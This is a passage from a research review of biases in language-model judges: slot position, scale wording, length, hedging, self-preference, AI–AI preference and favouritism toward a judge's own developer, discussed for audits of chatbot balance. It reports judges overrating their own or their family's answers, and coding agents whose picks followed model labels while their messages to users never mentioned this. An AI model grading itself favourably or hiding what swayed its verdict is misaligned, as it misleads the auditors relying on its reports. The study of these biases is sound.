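of the pairs, which is never less than half. A judge that has a real preference but makes random mistakes, choosing its preferred answer with probability p, will do so in 2p(1 − p) of them, which is never more than half. *Who Judges Matters* uses this boundary to diagnose judges. A reversal rate above 50% points to position-following, while a rate below 50% could be either. Its Llama and Qwen judges fell below the line. Its Gemma judge followed the first slot in an estimated 88% of its choices.

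Counterbalancing can also understate a real lean. If a judge chooses by position on 40% of pairs and assesses the rest on their merits, a true lead of 20 points will appear as 12. A chatbot that writes better arguments for one side could then pass as neutral. Zheng and colleagues dealt with inconsistent verdicts by counting a win only when both orders agree, but *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that this removes the unstable pairs without resolving them. The remaining pairs are mostly easy ones. It seems better to report the counterbalanced average with the reversal rate, so that readers can see how much of the evidence was unstable.

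Gondara and colleagues separate the two parts with simple arithmetic. Their judges gave verdicts from +2 (slot A is much better) to −2 (slot B is much better). If d is the average preference for an answer and b the average preference for slot A, then

verdict with the answer in slot A = d + b

verdict with the answer in slot B = −d + b

The slot bias, b, is half the sum of the two verdicts, and the real preference, d, is half their difference. For example, average verdicts of +1.2 and −0.4 give a b of 0.4 and a d of 0.8. The measured b was about −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, a bias towards the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron, a bias towards the first.

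Each judge also compared an answer with itself, where the only correct verdict is a tie. Qwen returned a tie in 99.6% of cases, DeepSeek in 95.8% and Nemotron in 42.3%. This check needs no human labels and would work just as well with answers about AI licences.

### Scales, labels and the order of a rubric

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time, but the rubric still lists its score descriptions in some order. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed only the rubric. They listed the descriptions of scores 1 to 5 in ascending, descending or random order, and replaced the numerals with letters or Roman numerals. Five judges scored 5,421 answers from four benchmarks, and the team measured how well their scores correlated with human scores or, where there were none, with GPT-4.1's scores.

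Changing the order of the score options had little effect on the larger judges. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on the biggest benchmark was 0.57 with the usual ascending order, 0.59 with descending order and 0.60 with random order. The small Qwen3-8B was much less stable. On a set of 320 answers, its correlation with GPT-4.1 fell from 0.66 to 0.55 with descending order and to 0.51 with random order. Using Roman numerals for the scores lowered its correlation with human scores on another benchmark from 0.50 to 0.46.

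Reference answers in the prompt had a stronger effect. When the reference answer had a score between 1 and 4, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges tended to give scores close to that number. A reference answer with full marks didn't have this effect and gave the best match with human scores. A stance scale has no full marks, so an auditor who adds one sample blog post labelled 2 may pull the verdicts towards 2.

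Judges also tended to give particular scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers on one benchmark a 5, and GPT-4o tended to give a 4. On a quality scale, this is leniency. On the IssueBench scale, 5 means wholly against the issue, so the same habit would make answers seem to oppose AI licences if the judge is drawn to the number itself rather than to rating answers as good. None of these studies tested a stance scale, but an auditor could check for this by scoring a sample again with the numbers reversed.

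The length of the scale also affects how closely model scores match human scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when a judge consistently scores too high or too low. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

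These differences are small for 150 items, and the best scale varied by task. On open-ended chat questions, the 0–10 scale did best, with 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5. The type of task made a bigger difference than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between people and models was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same but only 0.582 for rating the quality of summaries. The human panel was still reliable on summaries (0.930), so differences in people's tastes don't fully explain the low agreement. Rating the balance of an essay on AI policy is probably closer to rating summaries than to comparing sentences.

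A long scale also offers less detail than it appears to. The judges tested by Gondara and colleagues used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values on a 0–100 scale, mostly multiples of five. The team measured the effective number of levels as the inverse of the probability that two random answers get the same score. It was 7 to 10 for the 0–100 scale and 3 to 4 for the 1–5 scale. A difference between 71 and 73 therefore means little to an auditor.

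When a rubric has several criteria, such as OpenAI's five axes, their order can also affect the scores. Mikhailov and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2026) that found this effect when a judge rated the criteria together. Asking about each criterion separately would remove the effect, but in PRIMEAPE it lowered macro-F1 by 3 points when the judge had to explain its verdict. When the judge gave only its verdict, separate questions made almost no difference to the average match with human verdicts.

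### Longer answers

People often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes for good reason, since it may contain more. A judge has a length bias only if it favours length more than people do on the same answers. Mikhailov and colleagues could test this because human annotators had labelled all the pairs. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did so in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than people did.

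The gap averaged 4.7 points but varied widely. For overall quality, it was practically zero when the answers differed in length by less than a quarter, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. By criterion, the gap was largest for naturalness (6.5 points) and smallest for relevance (1.4).

PRIMEAPE can't show that length itself caused this, because the longer answers also differed in content. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and a reviewer checked the work, so the human figure also has some error.

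In experiments that add words without adding content, some newer judges penalise the extra length. Lukassen and colleagues padded one of two correct answers to maths and science questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padding, but all five judges from 2026 penalised it, often enough to count as biased when the padding was on the better answer. In Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), *Faithful or Fabricated?*, small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still shifted towards the padded text, by 4 to 11 percentage points under a plain prompt. An auditor therefore can't assume that a judge favours long answers, since a strong recent judge may be biased against them.

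In an audit about AI licences, length should not affect a stance score, but its effect on a balance score is harder to interpret. If a chatbot writes 900 words for licences and 400 against them, the shorter essay may really be worse, and the judge may be right to score it lower. In a test such as Paired Prompts, the auditor can check whether people choose the longer essay as often as the judge does when the lengths are very unequal.

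### Hedged answers

An honest answer about AI risk usually expresses a lot of doubt, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and there is little direct evidence on whether licensing would prevent one. If judges penalize doubt, they will tend to give lower scores to the more careful answers.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether wording that expresses certainty or doubt affects the verdicts of five judges. They took 2,000 answers to factual questions and produced three versions of each with the same facts: one plain, one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that", and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges saw a reference answer and had to decide whether each version was correct.

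Without added phrases, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers that GPT-4 had written. With phrases of doubt, it accepted 73.7%. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Phrases of certainty also led the models to reject some correct answers, but far fewer. When people did the same task on 100 of the questions, their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain answers and 87.0% for those with phrases of doubt.

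Hedging could also reverse a ranking. Llama 3 70B preferred the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after Lee and colleagues added phrases of doubt to the stronger model's answers. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the effect somewhat but didn't eliminate it.

These judges are old, and the larger ones were generally more robust, so the penalty may be smaller today. Later studies also found that judges favour confident wording, but they don't establish how strong the effect is in current models. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interview answers, and every model scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.61 and 3.28. Tapwal and colleagues rewrote one of two equivalent summaries in a more assertive tone, and their small judges again shifted towards it by 4 to 11 points. Asking the judges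 to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the shift to 8 to 14 points. It almost disappeared when the judges had to write down quoted evidence first and then score only from those notes. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and none of these studies tested the strongest judges of 2026 for hedging.

Those judges still react to tone. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the 2026 judges were at least as sensitive to the change as the older ones. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear, which would justify part of their lower marks. For AI risk, a fearful tone is the obvious concern, because a warning about extinction is more likely to sound alarmed than a reassurance is.

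None of the hedging studies used answers about AI policy, so what follows is inference. Suppose that a hedge lowers an answer's quality score by half a point, and that 70% of the answers that take AI risk seriously contain one, compared with 30% of those that dismiss it. The first group would then score 0.2 points lower on average even if both groups were equally good. If the dismissive answers hedged more, they would score lower instead. An auditor can count the hedges in each group to judge whether this bias is a concern.

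A judge scoring stance may mistake hedging for disagreement. "Licences would probably help, though the evidence is thin" supports licences with moderate confidence, but a judge could read the second half as an argument against them and give a 3 instead of a 2. Anthropic's rubric for opposing perspectives, by contrast, rewards hedging. Judges are only moderately good at rating how decisive a text sounds. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.55 and GPT-4o's at 0.64.

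A direct test on AI risk would be harder to build than the one on factual questions, because removing a hedge can change the claim. "I'm not sure, but 5 seconds is 5,000 milliseconds" makes the same claim without "I'm not sure, but". Removing "may" from "AI may cause human extinction" produces a different forecast, which a judge should probably score differently. An auditor would need people to rate both versions to find out how much of the change in score is justified.

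## Do judges favour their own writing?

Every language model has habits of phrasing, layout and argument, and when it judges its own answers, it is scoring text with those habits. Tone and hedging can change a judge's score, so these habits might too. A judge shows self-preference when it overrates its own text. This is difficult to measure because someone first has to establish what score the text deserves.

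### The raw gap and the corrected one

A judge giving its own answers higher scores than other models' answers doesn't by itself show self-preference, because a strong model's answers may be better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B judge pairs of answers, one from each model. Qwen chose its own answer in 52.3% of the pairs, and Llama chose Qwen's in 50.0%. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of the pairs, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers even though it chose them more often than Llama did.

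A better measure compares the judge with gold labels twice, once on its own text and once on everyone else's:

self-preference = (judge − gold, on its own text) − (judge − gold, on others' text)

Suppose a judge gives its own model's answers an average of 8.2 out of 10 and other models' answers 7.4, while human raters give the same answers averages of 7.9 and 7.3. The judge's raw gap is 0.8, but the human raters also found a gap of 0.6, so three-quarters of the raw gap reflects a real difference in quality. The judge is 0.3 too generous to its own model's answers and 0.1 too generous to the rest, so its self-preference is 0.2.

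The second bracket is needed because some judges are lenient with every answer. A judge that scored all answers 0.3 too high would overrate its own text without favouring it over other text.

The formula also assumes that the judge spreads its scores as widely as people do. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, drop that assumption and fit a regression, here in simplified form:

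judge's score = a + β × (human score) + γ × own + λ × family + e

"Own" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 if not, and "family" is 1 if a sibling wrote it, such as another GPT model. The slope β is how much the judge's scores change with quality as people see it, and γ is the self-preference. If β is 1 and the judge treats siblings like any other model, γ equals the corrected gap. If the judge compresses differences and β is 0.8, the gap of 0.6 that people found should be only 0.48 in its scores, and the self-preference in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.32.

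Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral answered 596 prompts for this study and then scored all 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on the same criteria, such as helpfulness and completeness. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no such tendency, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

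Noise in the human ratings could produce part of this pattern. The annotators' agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Noisy human scores make the regression underestimate β and attribute some of the real quality of a strong model's answers to γ. Strong models would then appear to favour their own answers, and weak models would appear to underrate theirs. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models in the group, also favoured its own answers.

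### Poor judges that look biased

Chen and colleagues use a simpler measure, the DBG score (from "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge"). It is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judges pick it. One subtraction is enough because a judge that must choose between two answers can't be lenient to both.

The study used 500 prompts from each of three datasets, covering general requests, translation and truthfulness, and presented every pair of answers in both orders. The majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 served as the gold standard. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, people and the gold judges gave the larger model similar win rates (63% and 66%), but they agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs.

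Small judges had by far the highest DBG scores. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and the one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are fairer judges.

Random guessing could also explain the DBG score of 41.7. Suppose a tiny model's answers should win 8% of comparisons, but the model can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If it picks at random, it chooses its own answer half the time and gets a DBG score of 42 points, even though it would choose any other model's bad answer just as often.

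Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation directly. They looked only at prompts where the judge's own answer was worse than its rival's. Then they replaced it with an answer from a different model that had also lost to that rival, and asked the judge again. The measure is

P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer)

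This is the corrected formula for the case where every gold score is zero. For the smallest Qwen model, using the answers that Chen and colleagues released, the first probability was 49.8%, about what a coin toss would give. The difference was −0.2 points, so none of the apparent self-preference remained.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the exercise for the experiments of four earlier papers, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, self-preference disappeared or turned negative. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own losing news summaries about half the time, but they chose other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

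What was left was unevenly distributed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
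| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

With the noise removed, the larger judges favoured themselves more, the opposite of the pattern in the DBG scores. The exact figures for the largest judges are uncertain because better models get fewer questions wrong, which leaves smaller samples. The overall findings held, with wider margins of error, when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that made the same mistake as the judge. This check tests whether a judge votes for its own wrong answer simply because it still takes that answer to be right.

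### Stronger judges

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found that being more capable doesn't protect a judge from this bias. They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. A fair judge would choose its own answer from such a pair no more often than its general tastes predict, so the team subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include the judge's own text. To exclude judges that were guessing, they required each one to pick the clearly better answer in at least 80% of easy pairs.

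The more capable judges were often no fairer than the others, and some of the best at recognising quality strongly favoured their own answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), which reviews this literature, reports that eight judges in the study favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

The method relies on the answers in each "equal" pair being close in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point difference treated as negligible. Three human experts who grouped deliberately difficult cases by quality agreed with the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time. That agreement is fairly good, but some of the preference judges show between "equal" answers probably reflects real differences in quality.

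Computer code avoids this problem because a program either passes a test or fails it. For *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), twelve judges had to decide whether programs would pass 5,685 tests, and the team had the true results to compare. The measure is a ratio:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

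A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and most judges scored above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.78, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B scored 5.97 and GPT-5 scored 20.15. The largest Qwen model scored 0.83, showing no clear effect in either direction.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in the group, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can have a ratio of 20 and still be right almost all the time, for example if it passes 0.25% of other models' failures and 5% of its own. A twentyfold ratio therefore doesn't mean a twentyfold distortion of anyone's score. GPT-5's bugs are also presumably subtler than a small model's, so any judge would miss more of them. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality.

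On instruction-following tasks with equally objective rules, such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. Judges showed significantly more self-preference in head-to-head comparisons than with yes-or-no rubrics.

The study's most useful results for audits come from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical chats with 48,562 human-written criteria, some about facts and some about tone. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points compared with a majority vote of five judges, while both Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than other models' answers. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for negative criteria, which describe a fault and lower the answer's score if the judge finds it.

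Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models. Eight of them, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without knowing who wrote them. The main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model's own judge)

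All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of the competing ones, giving them an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7. An auditor who relied on Sol alone would have reported Sol as one of the best models instead of one in the middle of the table.

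Random ranking might explain the Qwen results. A judge that ranks at random places every answer in the middle on average, and the other judges placed Qwen's answers near the bottom, so random ranking would raise them. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so random errors would have lowered them, but Opus ranked them almost a full place higher than the other judges did.

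GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It presumably scored the other models' answers even more strictly. This study's score measure uses only the first bracket of the corrected formula, so it doesn't adjust for a judge's general severity, which can hide self-preference.

Removing the rubric made no real difference to the bias, which was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. In a second task, where the models acted as doctors in 200 simulated consultations, the bias was roughly half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

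The gold standard here is the opinion of the other judges, because the physicians' review was incomplete. If Sol writes and judges medical answers by the same defensible but unusual criteria, it will get a high rank bias without having made a mistake, and only the physicians could determine whether that is the case.

### Where the preference might come from

One proposed cause is self-recognition, where a judge favours a text because it recognises the text as its own, but the evidence for this is thin. Żatuchin's review cites a study of summaries that linked self-preference to self-recognition, but also two others that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Ansari and colleagues found the bias in judges that weren't told who wrote each text, and it became slightly weaker when they were told.

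Familiar style is a more plausible cause. Text is predictable to a language model when it resembles what the model would write. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, found that judges gave higher scores to predictable text regardless of who wrote it. Self-preference would then be a by-product, since a model's own output is usually very predictable to it.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this view. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in every pair in the same attractive style, keeping the content much the same. Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Training two models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both. Neither result fully rules out the noise that Roytburg and colleagues identified, because DBG scores contain it before and after the change.

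Chen and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights, which determine how strongly one piece of text affects the processing of another. They found that judges gave more attention to their own answers than to the rival's. This extra attention may be how familiarity affects the verdict, or it may only accompany that effect.

A judge could also favour its own answers because they meet its standards, not just because they share its style. The training that shapes how a model writes also shapes how it scores answers. A model that has learned to end every medical answer with a list of warning signs may well mark down answers without one. This could be the most important cause of self-preference in audits of political balance. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models towards their own definitions of a fair answer, and a judge trained this way may apply its developer's definition even where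 the rubric doesn't specify what counts as fair.

### The dispute over AI–AI bias

Models may also have similar preferences in writing. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, July 2025) reported that language models favour text by language models over text by people. The researchers collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries from Wikipedia. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, each wrote their own version of every text. The same models then chose a product, paper or film based on two descriptions, one by a person and one by a model, shown in both orders.

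Judges might prefer the model's text only because it was better written. So 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, faced the same choices without knowing who had written which.

| Kind of text | GPT-4's version: chosen by models | GPT-4's version: chosen by people | GPT-3.5's version: chosen by models | GPT-3.5's version: chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
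| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues described the result as a possible form of discrimination against humans, who might have to pay for AI writing help to avoid a disadvantage.

Yu's comment *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (September 2025) questioned this reading. Nobody had told the models who wrote the texts, so they might have been reacting to a polished style rather than the author's identity. The human texts might also have been less polished, in which case part of the preference was deserved. Yu suggested adding texts by expert writers, and asked whether a preference for effective communication is a prejudice.

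*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answered that the human-written product descriptions and paper abstracts were typically expert work already, because shops often hire professional writers and researchers take great care over their abstracts. Volunteers had written the film summaries, but the team thought Wikipedia a sensible source because other sites often reuse its text. The team had also defined the bias as the amount by which models' preference for model text exceeds people's, which allows for texts that are simply better. On identity, the reply conceded that the models could be reacting to a characteristic AI style, but argued that treating a description's style as evidence about the product would still be an error. The logic is sound, but six raters per dataset are a weak basis for estimating the size of the gap between models' and people's preferences, and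 both sides wanted larger human studies.

The exchange did not settle whether each model prefers its own text or all the models prefer the same text. The data made it possible to test this, because the models that made the choices had also written the texts. In October 2026, Żatuchin rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and arranged them in a grid for each kind of text, with a row for each writer and a column for each chooser. On the diagonal, each model chose between a human text and its own.

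own-model premium = average of the 5 diagonal cells − average of the other 20 cells

Every writer and every chooser appears once on the diagonal, so it doesn't matter that some models write better or like model text more than others. For products, models chose their own text over the human one 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. For abstracts the figures were 60.5% and 61.5%, and for films 67.4% and 62.0%. The premium for a model's own text averaged 1.9 points over the three grids, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. When Żatuchin shuffled the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways, 17 gave a premium at least as large.

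The test had a 97% chance of detecting an own-model effect of 5 points, so an effect that large is very unlikely in these data, but one of 2 or 3 points could easily be present. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this commercial interest, but the original data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

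This finding is compatible with the medical study. In that study, a judge compared its own answer with seven others written by language models, so a slight preference for familiar style could determine the ranking. In the AI–AI experiments, judges always compared a model's text with a human's, and their shared preference for model text was much stronger than any preference for one model's style over another's.

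Żatuchin also applied the test to an older grid by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model, and found a premium of 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question gives the answer the model would have given anyway, so the test can't separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text that matches its own answer.

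### From quality ratings to audits of AI answers

None of these studies had judges score answers about AI policy for stance or balance, so we can only infer whether their findings apply there. The results from Ansari and colleagues give some reason to expect that the subject matters less than the judge. The rank bias they measured ranged from 0.91 to 1.54 places across medical specialties, but from 0.32 to 2.94 across judges. However, medical specialties such as cardiology and radiology are more similar to each other than to AI policy.

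Self-preference can raise a balance score just as it can raise a quality rating, because both rate answers from bad to good. A small effect would be enough to change a ranking, since four of the six models in Anthropic's audit scored between 94% and 97%. On HealthBench, self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points.

Anthropic's Paired Prompts partly guards against self-preference, because both answers in a pair come from the same model. A preference for familiar style would help the essay for AI licences as much as the essay against them. But the judge might overlook a weak argument in an essay by its own model, as GPT-5 overlooked failed tests in its own code, and rate the pair as even-handed where a stricter reader would not. Anthropic's Claude judge placed Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of Claude, but this raw gap doesn't rule out self-preference, because human raters might have placed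 them further ahead.

OpenAI's rubric looks more exposed to self-preference, because the judge has to find faults in a single answer, and Pombal and colleagues found the most self-preference in criteria of that kind. GPT-5 thinking judged both the GPT-5 models and their predecessors, so part of OpenAI's measured 30% improvement could be self-preference. Comparing its judgements with those of human raters on both generations would show whether it is.

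The effect on a stance score is less clear, because neither end of the scale is better. A judge's preference for an essay gives no reason to expect a shift from "mostly for licences" to "only for licences", or the reverse. But a judge may treat "neutral or balanced" as the mark of a good answer and give that label to its own model too readily. In the licence example, with 2,000 answers labelled 2 and a lean of −0.45, moving one in ten of those answers to a 3 would shrink the lean to −0.41. An auditor can test for this by using each score's distance from 3 in the corrected formula instead of the score itself. A negative result means that, relative to human raters, the judge places its own model's answers closer to neutral than it places other models' answers.

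Such a test needs about 400 human-rated answers from the judge's own model and 400 from others to detect a self-preference of 0.2 points with 80% probability, if the judge's single scores typically miss the gold label by a point. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) measured self-preference as part of an ordinary validation in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of language skills. They tested three judges from different companies and also compared the judges' scores with those of professional annotators.

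An easier fix is to keep a model from judging its own answers, but related models may favour those answers too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which overrated their own answers in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, also overrated those of related models. In the medical study, judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show how much judges favour the other model in their family.

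## Do judges favour the company that made them?

The judges in the medical study could have preferred their own family's answers because of a shared style. Own-developer bias instead depends on which company is involved, and it could affect an audit in two ways. A judge might score an answer higher because a label says that a model from the judge's developer wrote it. It might also score an answer differently because the text is about that developer, whoever wrote it. If a chatbot cites OpenAI's conduct as a reason for AI licences and an OpenAI model rates the answer, hiding the chatbot's name removes the first risk but not the second.

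### One answer under four names

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of labels while keeping the quality of the answers constant. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote four answers to each question. The researchers put these in a spreadsheet and shuffled four labels among them: claude-opus-3, claude-haiku-3.5, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, then had to pick the best answer to each question. Both are coding agents (language models with software that lets them open files and run programs). A judge that ignored the labels would choose each one 25% of the time.

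Each agent worked through 250 files of ten questions from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, and another 250 from ProofNet, a set of university-level proofs. Both agents chose the labels of the two larger models, Opus 3 and GPT-4o, well above 25% of the time. On the proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled claude-opus-3 37% of the time and the one labelled gpt-4o 26% of the time. With 2,500 questions, chance can't explain a gap of that size. On both datasets, Claude Code also chose each Claude label more often than the label of the other company's model of similar size.

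The results for Codex were less consistent. On the everyday requests, it chose gpt-4o more often than claude-opus-3, but the two small models' labels tied. On the proofs, the large models' labels tied, and Codex chose gpt-4o-mini more often than claude-haiku-3.5. Betley and colleagues base their main conclusion on the large models, so they count an own-company effect for Codex only on the everyday requests.

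The agents may have used the label as a clue to quality. Both favoured the labels of larger models, so they clearly did this to some extent, and Claude Code may have chosen claude-opus-3 because Opus 4.7 expects Opus 3 to be better at proofs. To check this, Betley and colleagues asked Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, in separate conversations, to rate from 0 to 100 how well each of the four models would do. For everyday requests, the choices went against the ratings. Opus 4.7 rated GPT-4o above Opus 3 but picked the Opus 3 label more often, and GPT-5.4 rated Opus 3 slightly above GPT-4o but picked the GPT-4o label more often.

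For the proofs, however, Opus 4.7's ratings agreed with its choices. A belief about capability could therefore explain the gap between 37% and 26%, so the gap is weak evidence of a preference for Anthropic. The evidence for own-company bias comes mainly from the everyday requests. Even there, comparing ratings with choices isn't conclusive, because the models gave their ratings without reasoning first, while the agents reasoned at length before choosing.

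Reputation is another possible explanation. A third agent, running Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, favoured the Anthropic labels on both datasets, though none of the four labels was its own. Claude Code's preference for Claude may therefore be partly due to a reputation that also influences other companies' models. Reputation wouldn't explain why Codex made the opposite choice on the everyday requests.

An auditor has a problem whichever explanation is right, because answers of equal quality received different verdicts. If the same thing happened in an audit of answers about AI licences, the chatbot whose name the judge favoured would appear to have the better arguments. The agents' commentary wouldn't reveal the error. In 1,500 grading sessions, none of the three agents' messages to the user mentioned that the labels had affected the verdicts or might have. Betley and colleagues didn't examine the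 agents' hidden reasoning in this test.

They also tried two instructions on the everyday requests. The first, to "load only the columns appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality", removed the label effect for Claude Code but not for Codex. The second, to load only the question and answer columns, removed it for both. These instructions work by keeping the judge from seeing the labels, so they don't show that a judge can disregard a name it has already read. An auditor who prepares the file can get the same protection by deleting the label column.

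### "Your own" and "another language model"

A judge that sees a company's name can infer several things, including whether the answer comes from its own maker and how good the writer is likely to be. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) left out company names. Each of their ten models chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences about characters, events, settings and styles. The same models then judged the sets for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the models wrote no text, the judges couldn't use writing style to identify who had made a selection.

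For every judge, the team found 40 pairs of sets, each with one set chosen by the judge and one by another model. The judge had given both sets in a pair almost the same score without labels. It then scored each set twice more, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". Judges scored sets 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale under the first label than under the second, and whether the label was true made no measurable difference. The table shows how five of the judges' scores changed when the labels were added.

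| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same gap, but Claude raised the scores of sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's. Checking only for inflated scores would have missed GPT-5.5's bias.

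The team repeated the test with research proposals, which are closer to the answers in an audit. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The direction of the label's effect depends on the criterion, so it would be risky to predict its effect on ratings of balance without testing.

These labels separate the judge from other models, not one company from another. Chae and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Saraf and colleagues (2025), that used real names on blog posts. The name Claude raised the scores and the name Gemini lowered them. As a result, Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, although both may only have been responding to the same reputations. An auditor can subtract reputation by bringing in judges from companies that have no stake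 in the comparison:

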